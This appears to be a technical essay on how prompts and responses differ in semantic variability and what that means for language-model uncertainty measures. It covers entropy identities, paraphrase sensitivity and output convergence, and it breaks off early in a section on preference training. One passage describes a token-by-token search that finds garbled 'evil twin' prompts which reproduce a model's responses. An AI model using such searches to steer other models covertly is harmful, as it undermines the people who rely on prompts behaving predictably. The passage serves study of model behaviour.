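# Semantic asymmetry between prompts and responses in language models, and how it affects measures of uncertainty

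## Prompts, responses and what an uncertainty measure is for

A language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and produces another text, the response. Very different prompts can lead to the same response. A competent model answers "Paris" to "What is the capital of France?", "Which city hosted the 1924 Summer Olympics?" and "Where does the Louvre stand?" Rewording a question can also change the answer. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a factual question that a small model answered correctly with "Greek". The model answered "film" to one paraphrase and "English" to another. The researchers had switched off all randomness in the model's output, so only the wording could have made the difference.

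The phrase "asymmetry in semantic variability" comes from *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which was first posted in June 2025 and appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS the same year. *Inv-Entropy* proposes measuring a model's uncertainty by estimating which prompts could have produced a given response. Song and colleagues give two reasons for reasoning backwards from response to prompt. One is their observation, stated in a single sentence, that prompts that differ in meaning can often draw very similar outputs from a model, while a small change to a prompt typically brings "only modest variation in output". The other is that automatically reworded prompts may drift away from the original meaning, so some should count for less. No experiment in the paper measures the asymmetry. The experiments measure how well the uncertainty score picks out wrong answers, and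 a score can do that well for reasons unrelated to the asymmetry.

That sentence makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The global claim is that prompts far apart in meaning often get responses that are close in meaning. The local claim is that when prompts are close together, their responses stay fairly close too. The Paris questions illustrate the global claim. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) illustrates the local one with a person who wants to know the capital of Scotland and might type "What is the capital of Scotland?", "Which city serves as the capital of Scotland?" or "capital scotland" without thinking about which to use.

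The global claim is plausible, at least for short factual answers. It would hold even for a model that never made a mistake, because Paris is the right answer to many questions. The local claim is less clear, because "small" could refer to the wording or to the meaning. Replacing "France" with "Finland" changes one word but should change the answer completely. The claim is more informative about a model's reliability if a small change means a paraphrase, which keeps the meaning, because a reliable model should give the same answer to every paraphrase.

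Read that way, the local claim is disputed. Work on prompt sensitivity, the degree to which responses shift when someone rewords or reformats a prompt, reports larger changes than "modest" suggests. Yu and colleagues found that a single paraphrase turned about a tenth of GPT-5's correct answers on one set of questions into wrong ones. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports that, for some models, two similar prompts about the same table of gene data produced lists with little overlap, even where each prompt gave steady results on repeated runs. By contrast, in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), the strongest models kept 97–99% accuracy on a law-school admission test whether or not the prompt told them to act as an expert or to answer in a fixed format. But total accuracy can hold steady while individual answers change, and those conditions varied only the instructions around the questions.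 Part of the disagreement may be about the word "typically". Yu and colleagues trained their paraphrase generator to look for failures, and a model whose answers usually hold but occasionally change would fit both the local claim and their findings.

### How a model samples a response

A model builds its response out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response s to a prompt x is therefore a product:

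p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

Language models sample their responses at random, so one prompt can give different responses on different runs. Formulas in this field therefore treat the response as a random variable, Y. Sometimes they also treat the prompt as a random variable, X, to account for the different ways people or programs might have phrased it.

A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draws are. The model first gives each candidate token a raw score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

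p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model can choose among only three tokens, "Paris", "Rome" and "London", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, "Paris" has a probability of 0.67. This rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at 2. At a temperature of zero, the software by convention always takes the token with the highest score. A measure of uncertainty computed from sampled responses therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model, and the same model appears less uncertain at 0.5 than at 2.

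### Judging whether two responses mean the same

Measuring how much a set of responses varies requires a way to tell a different answer from the same answer in different words. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". If a model alternates between those two sentences, its uncertainty is only about phrasing.

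Their test relies on entailment. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, and two texts mean the same if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction isn't enough, because "The Louvre is in Paris" entails "The Louvre is in France" but means something different. To apply the test at scale, Kuhn and colleagues use a smaller language model, DeBERTa, which classifies a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. They attach the question to each answer first, because a bare "Paris." asserts nothing. They checked the method against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. So a few per cent of the groupings behind any such measure are probably wrong, and probably more when the texts are longer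 or vaguer than quiz answers.

Embedding similarity gives a graded score, while two-way entailment gives a yes or a no. An embedding is a vector, a long list of numbers, that a model computes for a text so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Song and colleagues rescale it to (1 + cosine) / 2, so that it runs from 0 to 1. They also try entailment scores, averaging the two directions of entailment to get one number for each pair of texts.

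A graded similarity score suits a claim about "very similar" outputs, but it can also be high for answers that are related but not equivalent. An embedding may well place "Paris" and "London" near each other because both are European capitals, even though at most one of them answers the question. The asymmetry claim also compares variation among prompts with variation among responses, and the scores may not be comparable between the two. In the question-answering experiments of Song and colleagues, the prompts were whole sentences, with an added instruction to return only a name. A similarity of 0.8 between two twenty-word questions may not represent the same amount of difference as it does between two names, so a finding that responses vary less than prompts could partly reflect how similarity was measured.

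### Entropy

Entropy turns a set of probabilities into one number for how uncertain the outcome is. The formula is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. H is zero when one outcome is certain, and it is largest when all outcomes are equally likely.

Kuhn and colleagues give an example about the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.94. If a second model gives the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" with the same probabilities, the entropy over strings is still 0.94. But the first two answers mean the same thing, so the probabilities over meanings are 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, and the entropy falls to 0.33. The second model is much less uncertain than the first about anything a user would care about, and only the entropy over meanings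 shows this.

In that example the probabilities are given. In practice nobody can list every response a model might produce, so researchers estimate the entropy from a sample, often of ten or twenty responses. A small sample can miss some of the meanings the model could produce. Even if ten answers are identical, an eleventh might differ. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues point out in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the usual estimates take no account of these missing meanings.

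### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Entropy measures how much uncertainty there is but not where it comes from. Statisticians commonly distinguish two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the task. "Name a prime number below ten" has four correct answers, so a model can spread its responses over all four without missing any knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. If a model gives five different birth years for a minor medieval bishop, the question has a right answer that the model lacks. Sampled responses can vary similarly in both cases, but only the second gives a user reason to distrust the response.

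Song and colleagues match the two kinds of uncertainty with two procedures. They hold that rewording the prompt captures epistemic uncertainty, and that repeating the same prompt captures the aleatoric uncertainty that comes from random sampling. The match is rough, because answers to the question about the bishop would also vary when the same prompt was repeated, and they would vary because the model doesn't know the answer. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) instead divides uncertainty into ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in how tokens are picked. It counts the effect of rewording as input ambiguity, and estimates gaps in knowledge by comparing several versions of the model. So two recent frameworks attribute the same observation, an answer that changes when the question is reworded, to different causes. It would take evidence, not just the label "epistemic",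 to show that rewording reveals what a model does not know.

### Knowing when to distrust an answer

People want a measure of uncertainty so they know when to distrust an answer. A model can state a false answer as fluently as a true one, so it is hard to tell from the text alone which one it is. In slides for a 2025 talk, Song lists healthcare, law and autonomous systems as areas where such errors have serious consequences, and mentions selective prediction as a use for the measure. In selective prediction, a system gives its answer when the uncertainty is low, and otherwise holds it back or passes the question to a person.

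Uncertainty measures are still needed even as models improve. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 current models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. The versions are not pure paraphrases, so the drop does not measure sensitivity to wording alone. Someone who sees one response cannot tell whether the model gets that question right every time.

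To test an uncertainty measure, researchers run a model on questions with known answers, mark each response right or wrong, and check whether the wrong responses got higher uncertainty scores. They usually summarize the result with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong response has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. For example, if three right responses have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two wrong ones have scores of 0.4 and 0.9, there are six ways to pair a wrong response with a right one. The wrong response has the higher score in five of those pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect measure has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

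On TriviaQA, with OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5-Turbo, Song and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.788 for their own measure and 0.579 for semantic entropy, the entropy over meanings from the Paris example. A third measure, kernel language entropy, got 0.333, which is worse than guessing. Reversing the order of its scores would have given 0.667.

An AUROC depends on the experimental set-up as well as the uncertainty measure. When Song and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.4 on TriviaQA, the AUROC for semantic entropy rose from 0.579 to 0.732, probably because the answers sampled at 0.3 nearly always agreed, so the measure varied little between questions. Except on multiple-choice questions, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo decide whether each answer matched the reference answer, so any mistakes it made also affect the AUROC. And since the AUROC uses only the order of the scores, a hospital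 or law firm cannot tell from it how high a score should be before someone checks the answer by hand.

The hardest cases for these measures are persistent errors, wrong answers that a model gives under nearly every wording of a question. Repeated sampling produces no disagreement and rewording produces hardly any, so a measure based on variation in the responses assigns the wrong answer low uncertainty, as it would a correct answer that the model gives consistently.

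## The asymmetry written as entropy

The global claim is that prompts far apart in meaning often get responses close in meaning. It compares the variety of prompts with the variety of responses, and entropy can measure both. The comparison needs two further quantities, one for reasoning from prompt to response and one for reasoning from response to prompt.

The forward entropy is the uncertainty about the response that remains once someone knows the prompt. For a single prompt x, Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unknown*, define it as

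H(Y|x) = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x)

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Averaging this over prompts, with each prompt weighted by its probability, gives H(Y|X). The inverse entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about the prompt that remains once someone knows the response, averaged over responses in the same way. Claude Shannon introduced both quantities in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory, where X was a signal sent down a noisy line and Y the signal that arrived. He called the inverse entropy the "equivocation". With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, which is the entropy of a fair coin toss.

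Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It comes out the same whichever variable one learns first:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Moving the terms around gives

H(X|Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(Y)

So the inverse entropy exceeds the forward entropy when prompts are more varied than responses, and the gap equals the difference in variety. Random error alone does not create a gap. In one of Shannon's examples, a line carries equal numbers of zeros and ones and transmits one symbol in a hundred incorrectly. Both entropies are 0.081 bits per symbol. They are equal because zeros and ones are equally common at both ends.

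A model that always gives the same response to the same prompt has a forward entropy of zero, so the identity becomes H(X|Y) = H(X) − H(Y). Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011), in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, call this difference information loss. It is never negative, because a function can map several inputs to one output but not one input to several outputs. A deterministic model therefore has an inverse entropy at least as large as its forward entropy, whether its answers are good or bad.

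With random sampling, the forward entropy can exceed the inverse entropy. Suppose the only prompt is "Name a prime number below ten" and a model picks evenly among 2, 3, 5 and 7. The forward entropy is 2 bits, and the inverse entropy is zero because there is only one possible prompt. *The information loss of a stochastic map* (Fullwood and Parzygnat, 2021) handles this case by adding the forward entropy to H(X) − H(Y), which here gives −2 + 2 = 0. The sum equals the inverse entropy, which cannot be negative.

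### Eight questions and four answers

Suppose people ask a model eight questions, all equally often. Four have the answer "Paris" (the three Paris questions from earlier and one about the location of the Eiffel Tower), two have the answer "Rome", one has "Oslo" and one has "Bern". The model answers every question correctly, giving only the city's name, and its output involves no randomness.

| Answer | Questions with that answer | Probability of the answer | Uncertainty about the question, given the answer |
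|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 1/2 | 2 bits |
| Rome | 2 | 1/4 | 1 bit |
| Oslo | 1 | 1/8 | 0 bits |
| Bern | 1 | 1/8 | 0 bits |

Eight equally likely questions have an entropy of H(X) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The entropy of the answers is

H(Y) = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

The question settles the answer, so H(Y|X) = 0. The inverse entropy is the average of the last column, weighted by how common each answer is:

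H(X|Y) = ½ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25 bits

This equals 3 − 1.75, as the identity requires.

Every answer here is correct, so a high inverse entropy is not in itself a sign of error. A low one is not a sign of accuracy either, since a model that gave eight different wrong answers would have an inverse entropy of zero, because each answer would correspond to only one question. A model that answered "Paris" to every question would be right half the time, with an inverse entropy of 3 bits.

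The gap between the two entropies is no better a guide. A model that ignores the question and names a city at random, choosing "Paris" half the time, "Rome" a quarter of the time, and "Oslo" and "Bern" an eighth each, would be right about a third of the time. Its forward entropy is 1.75 bits and its inverse entropy is 3 bits, so the gap is 1.25 bits, the same as for the model that is always right. The gap depends only on how varied the questions and answers are, and both models have the same mix of each.

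### Which prompts to count

The 1.25 bits belong to the model together with those eight questions. Other sets of prompts give other results, even if the model never changes an answer:

| Equally likely prompts | Entropy of prompts | Entropy of responses | Inverse entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight paraphrases of "What is the capital of France?" | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| The eight questions above | 3 bits | 1.75 bits | 1.25 bits |
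| Those eight, plus eight unrelated questions with eight new answers | 4 bits | 3.375 bits | 0.625 bits |

In the first row, the answer "Paris" gives no information about which paraphrase someone typed. In the third row, twelve different answers are possible, and ten of them identify the question. An experimenter could get any of these figures from the same model by choosing suitable prompts.

The first row also depends on what counts as a different prompt. The eight paraphrases are different strings with the same meaning. If we count prompts by meaning, there is only one, so H(X) is zero and the asymmetry disappears. The global claim is about prompts that differ in meaning, so a test of it should group paraphrases among prompts as well as responses. Otherwise, adding paraphrases could increase the asymmetry.

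When paraphrases are kept separate, inverse entropy can fall as the model becomes less reliable. Suppose the model switches from answering "Paris" to all eight paraphrases to answering "Lyon" to one of them. Its inverse entropy falls from 3 bits to 2.46, because the answer "Lyon" reveals which paraphrase produced it. If the paraphrases are equally likely and there is no random sampling, inverse entropy is highest when the model is perfectly consistent. Someone who read a high value as a warning would therefore trust the model more after the mistake. The Inv-Entropy score of Song and colleagues is a different quantity, built from similarities between texts, so the example does not count directly against it. But it does show that the identity alone cannot justify their method.

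The information lost also depends on how often each prompt occurs. Baez and colleagues give the example of a function that sends two inputs, a and b, to one output. The function loses one bit if a and b are equally likely, but nothing if only a occurs, because anyone who sees the output can then infer a. Similarly, "Paris" leaves little doubt about the question if nearly every user of a service asks for the capital of France. Fullwood and Parzygnat therefore treat the same map with different input probabilities as distinct objects.

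Nobody has a list of all the prompts people might type, with their probabilities. The forward entropy at a single prompt does not need one: it takes only that prompt and repeated samples from the model. The inverse entropy at a single response does, because Bayes' rule gives

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / Σ p(y|x′) p(x′)

where the sum covers every candidate prompt x′, and someone has to supply the probabilities p(x). A method that reasons backwards from a response therefore relies on a choice about which prompts were possible, even if that choice is only to generate nine paraphrases and weight them equally.

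The average forward entropy, H(Y|X), also depends on the prompts, but for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues prove, for an idealised model, that response uncertainty falls as prompts include more task-relevant information. A request to "write an email about a meeting" allows a wider range of responses than one that gives the date, room and agenda. A test set of detailed prompts therefore tends to have a lower forward entropy than a set of vague ones.

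### Why the prompt is hard to recover

In the example, someone who knows the question can always predict the answer, but someone who sees only the answer can guess the question correctly at most half the time. By Shannon's argument, a long series of T responses could plausibly have come from about 2^(T × H(X|Y)) different series of prompts. For ten answers at 1.25 bits each, that is roughly 5,800 lists of questions, while each list of questions leads to exactly one list of answers.

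Shannon distinguished two obstacles to recovering a signal: noise, where the same input can produce different outputs, and distortion, where each input always produces the same output. The receiver can undo distortion only if no two inputs share an output. The eight-question model has no noise, but its distortion can't be undone. A model that samples at random has both noise and distortion, which is why *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) calls the relation between prompts and responses many-to-many. It defines the set of prompts behind a response y as all prompts whose responses match y within a chosen tolerance. A looser tolerance makes this set larger.

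Short responses make the prompt harder to recover. Mutual information cannot exceed H(Y), so an answer drawn from a narrow range carries little information about its prompt, no matter what method is used to recover it. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) presents a method that reconstructs prompts from as few as five text outputs, and reports that the method has trouble when the outputs are minimal or uninformative.

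A model's internal state preserves the information that distinguishes one prompt from another. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, for standard models with ordinary training, two different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states at the last token. They also compared the states for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any of the models they tested. From the internal states of GPT-2 Small, a small early model, they recovered every token of 100 prompts. Different prompts therefore merge later, when the model turns its internal state into text. Two questions that both get the answer "Paris" still produce different internal states, but a user who sees only the text cannot use that difference.

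### The local claim needs distances

Entropy cannot test the local claim, about small changes to a prompt, because it depends only on how likely the outcomes are, not on how similar they are. Suppose two models get the same four equally likely prompts. The first two prompts are paraphrases asking for the capital of France, and the last two are paraphrases asking for the capital of Italy. One model answers "Paris", "Paris", "Rome", "Rome", so rewording a question doesn't affect its answer. The other answers "Paris", "Rome", "Paris", "Rome", so its answer changes with every paraphrase. For both models, H(X) is 2 bits, H(Y) is 1 bit, the forward entropy is 0 and the inverse entropy is 1 bit.

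To tell them apart, one needs a distance between prompts and a distance between responses. Local sensitivity is then the ratio

d(y, y′) / d(x, x′)

where x and x′ are two nearby prompts and y and y′ are their responses. A ratio near zero means that the response hardly moved. Mathematicians call the largest such ratio over all pairs of inputs the Lipschitz constant, and *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) uses it as a measure of a neural network's stability. The local claim says "typically", so a typical ratio over nearby pairs would test it better than the largest, which a single bad paraphrase can determine.

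Researchers have computed related quantities, with different choices of distance:

- *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the distance between prompts as the share of tokens that differ. The test prompt was a row of 190 zeros, and the researchers counted how many altered versions changed the model's next token.
- Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derive an upper bound on how far the log probability of the next token can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. A bound on one token's probability does not settle whether the whole answer changes its meaning.
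- Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, divide the distance between two texts before a model processes them by the distance afterwards, so their ratio is the other way up. Both distances are between vectors inside the model, and the two texts must have the same number of tokens, which paraphrases seldom do.

None of these compares how similar two prompts are in meaning with how similar their answers are, which is what the local claim is about. That comparison requires a similarity measure for each side, scales that make the two comparable, and a baseline, because unrelated texts do not generally score zero. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) found an average cosine of 0.924 between random pairs of online comments with one embedding model and 0.111 with another. A simple correction is to divide each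 distance by the average distance between unrelated texts of the same kind, (1 − s) / (1 − b), where s is the similarity of the pair and b is the average similarity of unrelated pairs. Prompts and responses each need their own b. Sampled responses also need a second baseline, the distance between two responses to the *same* prompt, or random variation will look like an effect of rewording.

Differences in length make it hard to measure prompts and responses on a common scale. When Liu and Shu cut the same comments from 150 words to 10, their average cosine similarity fell from 0.968 to 0.904 with the first model and from 0.612 to 0.452 with a third, but stayed nearly flat with the second. With the two affected models, long prompts would look more alike than short answers even if their meanings were no closer. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no strong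 effect of length with its embedding model, but it compared paragraphs with their own paraphrases, whose shared meaning keeps similarity high regardless of length. The effect seems to depend on the model and the kind of pair, so it needs checking in each case.

In a long prompt, how much an edit changes the embedding depends on where the edit is. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text into documents or removed parts of them, and found that changes at the start lowered similarity by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. Many prompts consist of a long document followed by a one-line question. Changing "who" to "when" in the question barely changes the embedding of the whole prompt, but it should change the answer completely. The ratio is then very large even though the model is behaving correctly.

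A one-word answer causes the opposite difficulty because it either stays the same or becomes a different answer. The ratio is therefore zero for most paraphrases and large for a few. If one paraphrase in twenty turns "Paris" into "Lyon", the average change is small even though one user in twenty gets a wrong answer. A measure of meaning that is good enough to recognise paraphrases also puts them at a distance of zero, and the ratio would then divide by zero. For paraphrases and short answers, it is simpler to count how often the answer changes than to use the ratio.

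## How often different prompts get nearly the same response, and why

A direct test of the global claim would involve giving a model many prompts with different meanings and comparing the responses. Much of the evidence that language models converge comes instead from experiments that repeat the same prompt.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had typed to a chatbot, such as "Write a metaphor involving time". They chose 100 of them and drew 50 responses to each from more than 70 models. They then embedded every response and computed the cosine similarity between pairs of responses to the same prompt, either from the same model or from two different models.

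In the main results, the average similarity among one model's responses to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Very small models gave more varied responses. The average exceeded 0.8 on 20 of the 100 prompts for Qwen2-0.5B, compared with 88 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Responses from two different models to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Average similarity was only slightly lower for prompts that at least one human judge thought allowed more than 20 reasonable answers (0.800, against 0.837 for the other prompts).

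Repetition of this kind lowers the forward entropy, but it doesn't by itself make prompts harder to tell apart from their responses. Suppose two prompts each get a river metaphor half the time and a thief metaphor half the time. The response then gives no information about which prompt produced it, and the inverse entropy is 1 bit. If the model becomes repetitive and always answers "river" to one prompt and "thief" to the other, the inverse entropy falls to zero, because each metaphor identifies its prompt. If it always answers "river" to both, the inverse entropy stays at 1 bit. Repetition can therefore make prompts easier to tell apart, and an experiment that compares only responses to the same prompt cannot detect this.

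### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested whether the similarity scores show models repeating the same ideas. They asked 15 models, most of them newer, for metaphors about 12 topics, collecting 50 responses from each model on each topic. They then used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to identify what each of the 750 metaphors about time compared it to.

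A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses about time, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer images. The shares total more than 100% because 132 responses offered several metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled responses from 43 of the original models and found rivers in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, although Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, rivers and weavers. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics, so responses to other requests are probably more varied.

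They also measured how similar two responses are when they answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the responses by idea, and 0.72 when an algorithm grouped them by their embeddings. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Responses to the same prompt share a topic, a length and a tone, which alone brings the score close to the threshold.

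An effect remains after this correction. In the original data, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 under one sampling method, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. It is unclear how much of the effect is peculiar to language models, because people have also compared time to a river since antiquity and nobody has collected a matching set of human responses. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small human pilot but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

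Responses to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, whether they came from one model or two. Both teams used this number only as a baseline, but it is the most useful one for judging the global claim. The prompts had little to do with each other. For example, one asked for a blurb for an invented religion, and another asked what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. So for open-ended requests picked at random, prompts that differ in meaning do not usually get similar responses, and any convergence has to be among related prompts.

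That result leaves out the prompts most likely to share a response. When Jiang and colleagues built their collection, they set aside 8,817 closed-ended requests, about a quarter of the total after filtering. These included "Is a single cell visible under a microscope?" and "Can humans have natural golden bronze skin?" The two questions ask about different things, but a model limited to one word should answer "Yes" to both.

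### When the prompt itself changes

One smaller experiment in *Artificial Hivemind* did vary the prompt. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each of 30 of their requests, then drew 20 responses to every version from each of 42 models. The table compares this result with the others. All the comparisons use the same embedding model, so the scores are on one scale, but the first three rows are averages and the last two are medians.

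| Responses compared | What varied | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, same model | Random draw | 0.82 |
| A prompt and its paraphrase | Wording and random draw | 0.78 |
| Same prompt, different models | Model and random draw | 0.71–0.82 |
| Same prompt, different ideas | The idea expressed | 0.70–0.72 |
| Different prompts | The request itself | 0.11 |

Rewording the prompt lowered the similarity between responses by only 0.04. The distance between responses to unrelated prompts is 0.89 (1 − 0.11). Two responses sampled from the same prompt differ by 20% of that distance, and responses sampled from a prompt and its paraphrase differ by 25%. Most of the apparent effect of rewording is therefore random variation between samples.

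This supports the local claim for open-ended writing, where a response has no single fact to get wrong. It is weaker evidence about factual questions, since changing one date or name in a long answer can leave its embedding almost the same. The paraphrases were also mild.

Adding a few words that change the request has a larger effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues opened the prompt with "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés," the most common idea's average share of the responses they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The models could already produce the rarer metaphors but seldom did so in response to the plain request.

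Researchers have also tried replacing a prompt with very different text. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to generate 100 responses to each of 100 ordinary instructions. For each instruction, they then searched for a different string of tokens that would make the same responses as probable as possible. They started with GPT-4's guess at the original prompt and swapped tokens one at a time, keeping changes that made the responses more probable. The result was usually gibberish, such as "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" for "Name two ways to aerate soil".

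To measure how well a replacement prompt p imitates the original p*, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p* ‖ p) = average of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)]

where the average runs over responses d that the model gives to p*. The value is zero only if both prompts give every response the same probability. The garbled soil prompt scored 3.7. GPT-4's readable guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", scored 19.4. If these figures use natural logarithms, a typical response is about 40 times less probable under the garbled prompt than under the original, and about 270 million times less probable under the readable one. The garbled version beat GPT-4's guess for 92% of the instructions.

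These "evil twins" are good evidence that very different strings can get similar responses, but weaker evidence that prompts with different *meanings* can. The garbled soil prompt still contains "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two", so it may mean much the same to the model as the original. Part of the readable guess's poor score may also come from phrasing, because the divergence depends on wording as well as meaning. The search shows only that such strings exist. Hardly anyone would type one, so they add little to the inverse entropy of the prompts that real users send.

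The effect occurs in more than one model. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 garbled prompts to other models and had GPT-4 judge whether the responses answered the original instructions. Gemini Pro got the top rating on 75 prompts, GPT-4 itself on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36.

### Why different prompts share a response

The simplest reason is that one answer can be right for many questions, as "Paris" was for three of them earlier. How often this happens depends on the answer format. A yes-or-no response carries at most one bit of information, so for 1,000 equally likely questions, the inverse entropy is at least log₂ 1000 − 1, or about 9 bits. With four-option multiple choice, the minimum is about 8 bits. Both limits apply regardless of the model's accuracy.

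Different prompts get the same response much less often when answers are longer. If a model replies "The capital of France is Paris" to one question and "The Louvre is in Paris" to another, the responses differ in both wording and meaning. Two one-word "Paris" answers also differ in meaning when each is read together with its question, as in the test by Kuhn and colleagues. The Paris questions therefore support the global claim only if one compares the text of the answers rather than what they assert.

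Mild paraphrases may change responses so little because of how models are trained. The same question appears in many forms in textbooks, forums and quizzes, usually followed by the same answer. A model predicts this text better if it gives that answer a high probability after every version. Developers then train it further on examples of requests and good responses, again in many wordings. Testing this explanation properly would require training similar models with and without the varied wordings, which none of the experiments above did.

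There is some evidence that a model can do well on a common form of a task and poorly on a rare one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to make a word from the first letters of a list of words, and it succeeded 76% of the time. When they asked it to use the second letters, which is a rare request, it succeeded 3% of the time. An unusual wording of a familiar question may likewise get a worse answer than the usual wording.

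#### The pull towards probable outputs

Different prompts can also share a response because the model is unsure and falls back on something familiar. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the prompt, and the second measures how common that output is in general. On a task with one correct answer, a perfect model would give every wrong output a fit of zero, so commonness would not matter. Real models give some probability to several outputs, and the more common ones have an advantage.

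"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of GPT-4 on a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Another test used ordinary sentences with one word changed to an unlikely word of similar spelling. GPT-4 decoded "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" with "own" in place of "owl". Suppose the encoded letters favoured "owl" by 20 to 1, but "own" was 1,000 times as common in that position. Together, these would favour "own" by 1,000 to 20, or 50 to 1.

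Across these altered sentences, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the familiar version more often than the correct one. The messages with "own" and "owl" should decode differently, but both come out as "own", so the mapping is many-to-one and one of the answers is wrong. With a cipher that GPT-4 had hardly learned, the response could be almost unrelated to the prompt. GPT-4 decoded one message about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

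The prompt's probability mattered less than the output's, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences instead of decoding them, its accuracy was 21% for probable inputs and 11% for improbable ones. A rare input makes a task harder only if the task depends on experience with that particular input, whereas a common output has an advantage whenever the model is uncertain.

These models are old, and later ones do better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable. On tasks where o1 got nearly everything right, such differences had little room to show. For example, o1 sorted words about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order,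 but when the researchers made every word start with the same letter, it did better at alphabetical order, the more common task. Current models probably show these effects mainly on problems hard enough to cause errors.

A model that favours familiar outputs could give the same wrong answer to different prompts. For example, if it is uncertain about the capital of Australia, and "Sydney" is more familiar than "Canberra", it may answer "Sydney" to every paraphrase of the question. The agreement between its answers would then come from its uncertainty.

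#### Preference training and refusals

Most chat models go through preference training. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. Developers then adjust the chat model so that it gets higher predicted scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In a standard version of this method, the ideal result is

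p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

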